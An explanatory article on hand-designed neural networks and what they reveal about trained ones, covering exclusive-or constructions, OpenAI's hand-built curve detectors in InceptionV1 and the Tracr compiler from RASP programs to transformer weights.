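# Hand-designed neural networks and what they can teach about trained ones

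## What a hand-designed network is and what it could teach

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In almost every network in use today, an automatic procedure called training finds the weights from data. The weights of a hand-designed network are instead set by reasoning, so that the network carries out an algorithm known in advance. A person may work them out, a compiler may translate a program into them, or an AI agent may write them in code. Such networks matter mainly to interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks do what they do. Researchers can't look up whether an explanation of a trained network is right, but they can check an explanation of a hand-designed network against the algorithm it was built to carry out.

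### Neurons, layers and training

The smallest part of a network is a neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, forms a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the numbers that neurons produce on a given input are activations. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

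Training begins with random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the outputs, so the examples do not specify what any hidden neuron should compute.

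### Exclusive-or, solved twice

Exclusive-or takes two bits, x and y, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear formula can do this. The best linear fit outputs 0.5 for every input, as the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) works out in its chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*. Two ReLU neurons are enough, and the chapter gives weights for them:

relu(x + y) − 2·relu(x + y − 1)

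The sum x + y counts the ones. The first neuron passes the count along. The second stays at zero until the count exceeds 1, and its weight of −2 then pulls the output back down to zero. Here is another solution, also with two neurons:

relu(x − y) + relu(y − x)

At most one of these neurons is active at a time, and together they give the absolute difference |x − y|.

| x, y | relu(x+y) | relu(x+y−1) | Output of the counting network | relu(x−y) | relu(y−x) | Output of the difference network |
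|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks are exact, but their hidden layers represent the inputs differently. The counting network's hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't show which bit was the 1. The difference network's hidden layer distinguishes those two inputs but has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The networks' outputs also differ between the corners. At x = y = 0.5, the counting network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0. An explicit choice of weights like either of these is called a construction. It proves that a solution exists but doesn't show how many others there are.

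A network this small can be trained many times to check which solutions gradient descent tends to find. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on exclusive-or from different random starts. Of these, 296 reached a very strict loss target, and they fell into six types. Ignoring overall scale and a constant shift, 34 runs found the counting network, 83 found the difference network, and another 34 found the counting network's mirror image, which counts zeros. The most common type, with 88 runs, subtracts the distance between x + y and 1 from a positive constant. A reader who knew only the textbook solution and guessed that a trained network used it would therefore have been right in 34 of the 296 cases, or 68 if the mirror image counts.

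### The transformer

Most of the later cases concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or brackets. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and usually adds information about the token's position. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, and a final linear step turns the vector into scores for the possible outputs.

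A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. For each position i, a head uses three weight matrices to compute a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i from the residual stream. It scores every position j by the product q_i·k_j, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors, weighted by those fractions, and adds the result to the stream at position i. In language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

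Attention heads can be set by hand too. For example, one head and one MLP neuron can tell whether a bit string of any length contains more ones than zeros, provided the arithmetic is precise enough. If the head's query and key matrices are zero, all attention scores are equal, so the head averages the values. With a value of 1 for each one and 0 for each zero, the head writes the fraction of ones, m, into the residual stream at the last position. A neuron computing relu(m − 1/2) is then active exactly when ones are the majority. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers, also implements counting by zeroing queries and keys.

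### What people hope to get from them

Setting weights by hand is older than training. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled nerve cells as all-or-none units and showed that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, some net behaves as the expression describes. In the form now usually taught, a unit fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is 2 and "or" if its threshold is 1. Adding a unit that fires when "or" is on and "and" is off gives exclusive-or. McCulloch and Pitts also noted that nets built on different physiological assumptions can give the same results, though perhaps not in the same time.

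The practice has returned with AI coding agents as the designers. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had these agents write transformer weights with all training forbidden. With the strongest agent, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 examples the agent had never seen. The agent mostly translated known algorithms. For the greatest common divisor of A and B, it repeated one small block that replaces the pair with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. The difference network above also computes |A − B|.

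Advocates of hand-designed networks make three claims for them, and the claims need quite different evidence.

The most modest lesson from a hand-designed network is that its architecture can do a particular task. The weights and a proof that they work are enough to show this, regardless of what training would do.

A bolder claim is that hand-designed networks can test interpretability tools. It makes sense to try a tool meant to recover a network's algorithm first on a network whose algorithm is known (the ground truth). Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights, was built for this purpose. But a tool could succeed on tidy hand-set weights and fail on trained weights, or the reverse, so the claim depends on how closely the test networks resemble trained ones.

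Finally, a construction can suggest the hypothesis that a trained network solves the task the same way. We can test this only by looking inside trained networks. For exclusive-or with two neurons, the hypothesis is sometimes right.

Hand-designed networks also differ in whether the designer studied a trained network first. Some designers work out the weights from the task alone and compare them with a trained network only afterwards, if at all. Others inspect a trained network, form an explanation of some part of it, and write new weights from that explanation alone, as researchers did with curve detectors in a vision network. If the rebuilt part works like the original, that is good evidence for the explanation, but poor evidence that reasoning about a task predicts what training will produce, because the designer had already seen the trained network.

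### Four ways for two networks to match

"The trained network does the same thing as the hand-designed one" can mean at least four things, each stricter than the one before.

1. Outputs: the networks give the same answers on the inputs of interest. The counting and difference networks match in this sense on the four bit pairs.
2. Algorithm: they get to the answers by the same steps. The counting and difference networks do not.
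3. Encoding: they also write the intermediate results in the same form. A count of ones might sit in a single neuron as 0, 1 or 2. It might equally be spread over three neurons, one for each possible count, with only the right one switched on (a one-hot vector).
4. Weights: the numbers themselves agree. In the counting network, relu(2x + 2y − 3) can replace relu(x + y − 1) without altering any activation on the four inputs, since both are 1 at (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere. The weights differ and nothing else does.

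Networks that agree on one level may differ greatly on the next. Theiss and colleagues studied networks with spare neurons that computed the same function on all inputs, not only on the four corners, and found that their patterns of activation could be almost uncorrelated. Duplicating neurons, rescaling them, or adding neurons with no effect on the output was enough to cause this. Networks that computed different functions could also have highly correlated activations. Activations can vary less if something favours small weights. For each of the six exclusive-or types, the versions with the smallest total squared weights all share one pattern of similarities between inputs.

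Interpretability researchers care most about the algorithm level, and it is also the hardest to pin down, as the counting network shows. Its first neuron is positive when at least one bit is 1, and its second is positive only when both are, so the network could equally be described as computing "or, and not and". A standard way to choose between descriptions is an interchange intervention, which replaces one neuron's activation with its value on another input and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. If the input is (1, 1) and the first neuron is given its value from (0, 1), which is 1 instead of 2, the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The counting description predicts this result, whereas the logical description predicts 0. But if the experimenter records only whether the output is above one half, −1 and 0 both count as "no". The two descriptions also agree on every other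 single-neuron swap under this threshold, so both pass the test.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each on exclusive-or, then searched it exhaustively for explanations in terms of logic gates. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network's parts, that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they used interchange interventions to test them and found that both fitted perfectly in many different places in the network. Larger networks of this kind allowed more explanations, while training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not appear in large language models,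 but they think anyone who believes this should show why.

If we know which algorithm the designer built into a network, we can tell when a tool has missed it. But other descriptions of the network may also meet the tool's criteria, as they did for the counting network.

### What can be represented and what training finds

The main worry about using hand-designed networks to understand trained ones is that a network may be able to represent an algorithm that gradient descent might not find. Theorists call what a network can represent its expressivity, and what it can learn through training its learnability. One well-known kind of expressivity theorem shows that a large enough transformer can approximate a very broad class of functions from sequences to sequences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights,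 or that those weights will keep working on longer inputs.

A network with two ReLU neurons can compute exclusive-or, but Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, found that such networks learned it in only 23% of runs with plain gradient descent and 28% with Adam, a popular variant. With seven neurons, the figures rose to 89% and 97%. Training may be unlikely to find the smallest network that can do a task, which is often the one a designer would be proudest of. *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives a similar warning about the textbook solution, saying that gradient descent would usually not find such clean whole-number weights. That is true of the raw weights, but as the six types show, they can look fairly clean once their arbitrary scale is removed.

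For transformers, the best evidence comes from Altabaa and colleagues, who compared the predictions of seven theories with what small transformers learned on 19 tasks. They found that predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, partly because the latter often rest on a handcrafted construction that training may not find. Under two of the more permissive theories, 17 of the tasks counted as easy, but the trained networks learned 8. One of those theories only sets an upper limit on what transformers can compute, and the other allows unlimited computation at each position, so neither provides a practical set of weights.

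C-RASP, the counting language, did much better. Programs in it exist for seven of the tasks, and training succeeded on all of these except checking one kind of bracket nested to any depth. This seems to be decent evidence that constructions can predict what training will achieve, at least when the language is narrow. C-RASP was also wrong in the other direction, since the transformers learned a simple lookup task that no C-RASP program can do because its attention heads cannot choose where to look based on content. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) tries to turn such programs into predictions about training. It counts the constraints that a wide network must satisfy to implement a narrow hand-written one, and derives from this how many examples learning should need. However, Altabaa and colleagues judged success in their experiments by correct outputs, so the six successes don't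 show whether the trained transformers count as the C-RASP programs do.

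## Curve detectors in a vision network, rebuilt by hand

One of the larger hand-designed networks came from studying a trained one. Researchers at OpenAI spent months on ten curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier. Chris Olah, who led the team, then wrote a short program that filled in the weights of a blank network so that it would detect curves too. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) called the result an "artificial artificial neural network".

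The classifier, InceptionV1, dates from 2014 and sorts photographs into categories, many of them breeds of dog. It is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron takes its input from a small window, and the network slides this window across the whole image, using the same weights everywhere. A single neuron therefore produces a grid of activations, one for each position. InceptionV1 was trained only to name the right category, not to detect curves.

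### What the ten neurons respond to

The ten neurons are in the fifth layer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that the neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most to one orientation, and together they span the full circle. When the team searched for the image that would most activate one of the neurons, they got a curve. When they slowly rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its activation faded and the next neuron's rose. They also drew artificial curves, and found that each neuron responded strongly only to curves near its expected orientation, and not to straight lines or sharp corners.

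The results are less clear-cut for photographs. For one of the ten neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by eye without seeing the activations. Images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the neuron's average activation over the dataset. Some of the rest probably reflects labelling errors, since many images that seemed to have no curve turned out to contain a faint one. The neuron is inactive at about 90% of positions, and most of its activations are weak.

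### From stripes to curves

The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2π(x cos θ + y sin θ)/λ + φ)

Here θ sets the angle of the stripes, λ their width, φ their position and σ the size of the patch. A neuron with these weights responds to an edge or a thin line at one angle. The filters in InceptionV1 are messier than the ones this formula produces, but recognisably similar.

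A Gabor filter that responds to an edge stops responding if light and dark are swapped. The second layer fixes this by adding the outputs of filters that are negatives of each other. If z is the output of one filter before its ReLU, the pair gives relu(z) + relu(−z) = |z|, which is how the difference network solved exclusive-or. The sum is a proto-line, which responds to a short edge whichever side is darker.

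In the third layer, line detectors combine proto-lines that lie end to end, and the first tiny curve detectors appear. The fourth layer has larger "early curve" detectors. The ten neurons in the fifth layer take their input mainly from the line and early curve detectors.

In most of these steps, the detector for a shape has positive weights from simpler detectors placed along that shape, provided their orientations match the tangent at each point. For example, the connection from one early curve detector to one full curve detector is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights forming an arc across the grid, with small negative or zero weights around it. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. The full curve detector in effect adds up the evidence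 that the image bends the right way at each point and subtracts the evidence that it bends the other way.

This account simplifies the trained network. Each grid is the product of two sets of weights and ignores the ReLU between them in the real network. The account also leaves out a long tail of small weights from other neurons, many of which the team could not explain.

### One pattern at many angles

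The curve circuit has around 50,000 weights. Nobody could explain that many one at a time, but most of them are rotated copies of others. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, wrote the symmetry as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a and b are neurons in successive layers and T replaces each with its rotated counterpart. The weights between two curve detectors then depend only on the angle between them, apart from a rotation of the grid itself. If ten early curve detectors feed ten full ones, there are 100 grids, but only ten of them need explaining. Over the whole curve circuit the saving is roughly fifty-fold. Olah and colleagues compare it to finding the same function pasted many times into a computer program: an engineer who notices the repetition has to understand it only once.

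The symmetry also explains how a short program could write so many weights. The designer describes one detector as a function of its angle, and the program repeats it at the other angles. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in hundreds of neurons over five layers.

The copies in the trained network are only approximate. Some families lack a member, and a neuron's connections may differ slightly from those of the others in its family. A program that generates exact copies omits these exceptions, which may matter to the classifier.

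Olah's team also tested the symmetry by training a new network. They loosely modelled it on InceptionV1, forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies, and trained it on the same photographs. Its accuracy was very poor because they made no effort to tune it, but it still learned curve detectors and counterparts of several other rotated families, which is evidence about what gradient descent finds.

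### How close the copy comes

Cammarata and colleagues compared the two networks by showing both of them drawn curves of varying radius and orientation. They report that the hand-built neurons approximate the trained ones across that range.

The hand-built curve neurons lack the robustness of InceptionV1's, which respond in much the same way whatever the curve's colour, brightness or texture. The trained neurons also respond slightly more strongly to curves with different colours on each side. Some of the missing circuitry is known. InceptionV1's detectors for horizontal lines receive positive weights from units that respond to a change of colour across the line, and negative weights from units that respond to a change along it, for all hues. A designer could presumably add this. *Image Model Interpretability*, a table of open research problems, includes the question of how well people can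 hand-code curve detectors and whether they can include colour.

Drawn curves are also the easiest test for the copy, since they isolate the feature it was built to detect. On photographs, where clear curves are rare and most activations are weak, the small weights that the designer left out could account for more of the behaviour. A stricter test would replace the trained neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-made ones and measure how many more photographs the network misclassified. The Tracr paper later proposed a similar replacement using compiled parts.

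### What a successful rebuild proves

Olah offered the rebuild as one answer to the worry that people who study neurons for long enough will see patterns that aren't there. In a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he called being able to write the weights by hand "a very high standard" for understanding.

Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand is in one sense a strict test of the explanation, because every weight needs a value, whereas a verbal account can skip steps without anyone noticing. If the tangent rule had been too vague or wrong, the artificial neurons would have responded to the wrong things. The rebuild shows that the main mechanism, without the many small weights, is enough to produce neurons that respond to drawn curves roughly as the trained ones do.

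Rebuilding the circuit by hand shows that the tangent rule is enough to detect curves, but it is much weaker evidence that the trained network works the same way. Any competent curve detector responds to curves, so the task partly guarantees a good match on drawn curves, just as the counting and difference networks both had to give the right answers for exclusive-or. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the tangent rule comes from its weights, which contain the arcs.

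A match between the oddities of the hand-built and trained neurons would be more informative. InceptionV1's curve neurons respond slightly to short lines sticking out at right angles to a curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team guessed, among other explanations, that this "combing" might come from spokes and clock faces in the photographs, or that it might be a side effect of a convenient way to wire up a curve detector. The side-effect explanation would be much more plausible if a designer got combing without planning for it.

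Olah and colleagues called the exercise a "cleanroom reimplementation". In software, this usually means that one group studies a product and writes a description, and a second group that has never seen the original builds a new version from the description alone. Olah did not consult the original weights while setting his own, but he had also been the first to work out how curve neurons are built from lines and edges, so he could have drawn on knowledge missing from the written explanation. Having someone unfamiliar with the original network rebuild it from the article would better test whether the explanation is complete.

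The rebuild also covers only a small part of the network. According to Olah's slides, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the 50,000-weight circuit was probably the largest anyone had carefully understood, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions of weights.

### The missing curve detectors

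The team's plots showed two large gaps in the range of orientations that the ten neurons cover. The team knew of other neurons that helped fill these gaps, including "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different angles. But their method examined one neuron at a time, which makes it hard to see a feature spread over several neurons.

Three years after the rebuild, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the same layer with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to write a layer's activations x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time:

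x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, which may involve many neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on input x. Gorton trained the autoencoder on 5 billion sets of activations. Some of the features it found closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to several orientations that had no neuron. A double curve neuron split mainly into three features: a left curve, a right curve and a remaining double curve. When Gorton raised the penalty on using many features at once, the double curve weakened and the two single curves grew stronger. This suggests superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Gorton presents these results as early examples, not a systematic survey.

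The hand-built network could not have revealed the curve features hidden in other neurons, because its designer compared it only with the neurons he already knew about. Rebuilding part of a network by hand can show that an explanation is wrong, but it is a poor way to find what the explanation leaves out.

More recent work casts doubt on whether there is a definite number of curve detectors to find. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, with Cammarata among them, argue that neurons and autoencoder features both break up a single continuous object. Their tool allows one feature to occupy a block of several directions instead of just one. They gave it blocks of 16 directions and swept a drawn curve through every orientation θ. A single block stayed active throughout, and its contribution to the layer traced a closed loop, which they split into waves:

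m(θ) = a₀ + Σ (a_k cos kθ + b_k sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes all orientations. The second has the same value for a curve and its upside-down copy, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues conclude that the long list of separate curve features comes from the autoencoder, not from InceptionV1.

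This is compatible with the hand-built network. Ten neurons with overlapping, bump-shaped responses also trace a closed loop in the space of activations as a curve turns, so a description in terms of neurons and one in terms of a loop can both fit the same numbers. The two descriptions differ in what they treat as the natural units of the encoding. Running the same sweep on the hand-built network would show whether its loop has a similar mix of waves, which would be a finer comparison than checking whether each neuron prefers the right angle.

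Fel and colleagues chose curve detectors to try their method where the answer was already known. However, only the hand-built copy has an algorithm known by design. The answer for InceptionV1 is an explanation people reached by studying the network, and Fel and colleagues revise it based on their own results.

The OpenAI team also saw curve detectors in several other convolutional networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, though Olah and colleagues described their evidence as anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports them in the second layer of a vision transformer, a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches. Each of these detectors, found with a sparse autoencoder, also prefers one angle, and together they span the range of angles. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the weights connecting such features recur across networks too. That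 can't be literally true of the transformer, which has no sliding 5 × 5 grids in which an arc of positive weights could form, so its curve circuit must differ at least in part from the one Olah rebuilt.

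## Tracr: a compiler from programs to transformer weights

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, translates a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. It doesn't need a trained network to start from, whereas the OpenAI team spent months studying one before Olah could write curve detectors by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents the compiler as a laboratory for interpretability, where researchers know each network's algorithm because they wrote it.

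### RASP, the language of the programs

The programs are written in RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* to allow only operations a transformer can carry out. C-RASP, the counting language that predicted training fairly well, is a later and narrower relative. A RASP program works with sequences of the same length as the input, and with square tables of yes-or-no entries that have one row and one column per position.

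A *sequence operation* is a function that turns the input into a sequence of the same length. Of the two built-in operations, `tokens` turns "hello" into [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` turns it into [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

*Elementwise operations* apply the same function at each position separately, as the MLP does in a transformer. For the input "hello", `3 * indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12], and the test `tokens == "l"` gives [0, 0, 1, 1, 0].

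Only *select* and *aggregate* move information between positions. Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and checks the condition for every pair. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the condition that the key is smaller than the query, the result is this table, called a selector:

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
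| query 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aggregate takes a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values in the columns marked 1. If the values are [10, 20, 30], the first row keeps 10, the second averages 10 and 20, and the third averages all three, giving [10, 15, 20]. Together, select and aggregate describe one attention head in which each position either attends to another or ignores it completely. To reverse a word, the selector matches each position with the one equally far from the other end, and aggregate copies the single letter there.

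Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the 1s in each row, which gives 1, 2 and 3 for the table above. If the selector pairs each token with all identical tokens, the widths are the number of times each letter occurs, so "hello" gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Tracing the dependencies between a program's operations shows how many layers and heads it needs. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best of four runs on each task reached at least 96% accuracy. They left converting programs into weights to others.

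The attention patterns agreed with the programs much less often. They fully matched in only one network, which counted tokens with the help of a start marker. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but transformers with one layer sorted about as well, apparently by counting how often each letter of a small alphabet occurred. When Weiss and colleagues penalised departures from the program's attention patterns during training, transformers learned similar patterns on three of the harder tasks and scored over 99%. The programs were thus a good guide to the size of network that could learn a task, but they didn't reliably predict the algorithm it would learn without this penalty.

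### From program to weights

The main example in the Tracr paper computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles a program like this in six steps.

1. It traces the program to build a graph. Each operation becomes a node, with `tokens` and `indices` at one end and the output at the other.
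2. It lists the values that each node could take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance.
3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-engineered parts. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and select-aggregate pairs become attention heads.
4. It assigns the parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on, and puts parts that can run in parallel side by side. The method is a rule of thumb, so the network may have more layers than it needs.
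5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and stacks the parts into a model. The model is still in an intermediate language, Craft, in which every dimension has a name.
6. It merges the parallel parts, splits the attention matrices into separate query, key, value and output matrices, and writes out the final numbers.

The private dimensions in step 5 matter because layers can only add to the residual stream. If two variables with values 1 and 2 shared a dimension, it would hold 3, and later layers could not recover the two values. Tracr avoids this by keeping variables in orthogonal subspaces (sets of dimensions at right angles to one another), so a layer can read one variable without interference from the rest. A numerical variable takes up one dimension, which holds its value. A categorical variable is a one-hot vector, with one dimension for each possible value.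 Each variable's dimensions stay reserved through the whole network, even if only one layer uses the variable.

One-hot vectors also make it easy to turn an MLP into a lookup table. The hidden layer has one neuron for each possible input value, and the neuron's outgoing weights write the corresponding answer. For `is_x`, the table holds a 1 for the token x and a 0 for every other token. An operation with two inputs needs a neuron for each pair of values, so two variables with 10 and 20 possible values need 200 neurons. If a and b are the dimensions for the two values in a pair, the neuron computes relu(a + b − 1), which is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. This is the second neuron of the counting network for exclusive-or. For numerical inputs, the hidden layer sorts the number into narrow ranges and the output layer writes one answer per range. This is an approximation, but Tracr can place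 the ranges around the values it listed in step 2.

A selector becomes the matrix that produces attention scores. We can write the score q_i·k_j as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where x_i and x_j are the residual streams at the two positions. Tracr sets

W_QK = 100 · (S + ½ B)

S encodes the selector. For each pair of query value and key value, its entry is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. All its other entries are zero, so unrelated variables don't affect the attention scores. With scores of 1 and 0, the softmax would give a selected token only about 2.7 times the attention of an unselected one. The factor of 100 raises that ratio to e¹⁰⁰, so the selected tokens share practically all the attention equally.

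B handles rows in which the selector marks nothing. Softmax fractions add up to 1, so a head must attend to something. Tracr therefore requires every input to begin with a special token, BOS (beginning of sequence), and B gives that token a score of 50 from every position. This score is lower than that of any selected token and higher than that of any unselected one, so BOS receives the attention only when no other token is selected. Lindner and colleagues note that trained transformers sometimes treat the first token similarly.

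### Counting x's on a four-letter input

The compiled network for `frac_prevs` has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Six hold the token (a, b, c, x, BOS or padding), five hold the position, from 0 to 4, and one always contains 1, for use as a constant. That leaves one dimension for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`. On the input "xacx", with BOS in front, the stream ends up as follows at the four letters:

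| Variable | Dimensions | Written by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | 6 | input | x | a | c | x |
| indices | 5 | input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| one | 1 | input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is_x | 1 | first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr's transformers alternate between attention and MLP layers and always start with attention. This program's first step needs an MLP, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP then looks up each token and writes `is_x`.

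The second attention layer computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. From the position of the letter c, the scores are 50 for BOS, 100 for each of x, a and c, and 0 for the final x. After the softmax, x, a and c each get a third of the attention, and BOS gets less than one part in 10²¹. The head averages `is_x` over the three letters, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and writes the result. At the final x, it averages over all four letters and gets 2/4. The second MLP does nothing, and the output step reads the last dimension.

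This is the same averaging as in the majority detector described earlier, except that it is restricted to earlier positions and the compiler produces the matrices.

### Sorting

A second program, `sort_unique`, sorts numbers that are all different. It counts how many of the other numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. For 30, 10, 20, the places are 2, 0 and 1. (The listing in the paper compares with ≤, which would move every number one place too far. The text describes the strict comparison, which works.)

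Counting is awkward for an attention head, because it can only average. Tracr therefore raises the attention score of BOS to that of a selected token, and gives BOS the value 1 and all other tokens the value 0. If the head selects w tokens besides BOS, the average is x = 1/(1 + w), and the following MLP recovers w = 1/x − 1. In the example, the head outputs 1/3, 1 and 1/2, which the MLP converts to 2, 0 and 1. The MLP writes these counts as one-hot vectors, because Tracr's heads can only compare categorical variables. The second attention layer then copies each input number to its place, and the last MLP does nothing. A trained network might well store the place as a single number instead, as Lindner and colleagues found when they used gradient descent to compress the network.

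Two equal numbers would get the same place. Weiss and colleagues had solved this in RASP with a combined selector, which marks a token if it is smaller, *or* if it is equal and comes earlier. Tracr doesn't support such combinations, and for "or" the reason is how attention works. Adding two score matrices gives 200 to a token that meets both conditions and 100 to a token that meets one. With BOS at 150, only tokens that meet both outscore it, so the sum implements "and". For "or", both kinds of token should get equal attention, but the softmax gives nearly all of it to the one with 200. Lindner and colleagues proved that if the two selectors read separate variables, then apart from special cases no score matrix built from those variables can do better. Their sorting program instead breaks ties by adding a small multiple of the position to each number.

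With changes of this sort, they compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, including a check for balanced brackets.

### What the networks are for, and how they differ from trained ones

Lindner and colleagues suggest four uses for compiled networks. First, the networks can serve as test cases for interpretability tools, and eventually as benchmarks. Other researchers had already used Tracr to test ACDC, an automatic circuit finder, by the time of the paper's final version. Second, researchers can swap a compiled part into a trained network, the stricter test that the hand-built curve detectors never had. Third, they can study a phenomenon such as superposition in a network they otherwise fully understand. Fourth, compiled networks may help people form concrete hypotheses about how a transformer could carry out an algorithm, although Lindner and colleagues warn that trained networks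 may use a greater variety of algorithms than Tracr does.

Compiled networks differ from trained ones in ways that limit their value as test cases. Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, a step in most language models that rescales the residual stream at each position to a standard size. With it, the 1/3 that `frac_prevs` stores for the letter c would become larger or smaller depending on what else was in the stream. Tracr's attention heads compare only categorical variables and either select a token or ignore it, whereas a trained head can attend to some tokens more than others. The programs also give one definite answer, while a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and its parts often make some tokens only a little more or less likely.

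Tracr's weights also look different from trained ones. They are mostly zero, and its private dimensions waste space that a trained network would probably reuse. The Tracr paper gives no figures comparing its weights with trained ones, but *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for small MLPs that play the video game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, wrote one network's weights directly, in a single reply and without running any code. About 4% of its weights were non-zero, with a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. In a network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights were non-zero, with a median size of 0.08 and a maximum below 9. Large weights make neurons act as on/off switches, much as the factor of 100 does for Tracr's attention heads.

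These differences could make a bad tool look good. Each variable in a Tracr network lines up with particular dimensions, so a tool that only examines one dimension at a time could recover the whole algorithm, then fail on a trained network that spreads its variables over many dimensions. Rotating the residual stream would remove this shortcut. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Failing such a test doesn't prove that a tool is bad either, because the tool may rely on some property that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

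Better compilers could fix many of these problems, but Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model. Weiss and colleagues had made the same point about RASP, arguing that people can't write a strong language model in any programming language, so a compiler would have nothing to translate. Even small tasks can be hard to program by hand. For example, when Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to the images, its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and a trained network of the same shape got 97%. The same model had written networks that played Breakout well, but a few rules are enough to play that game.

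### Other ways to program a transformer

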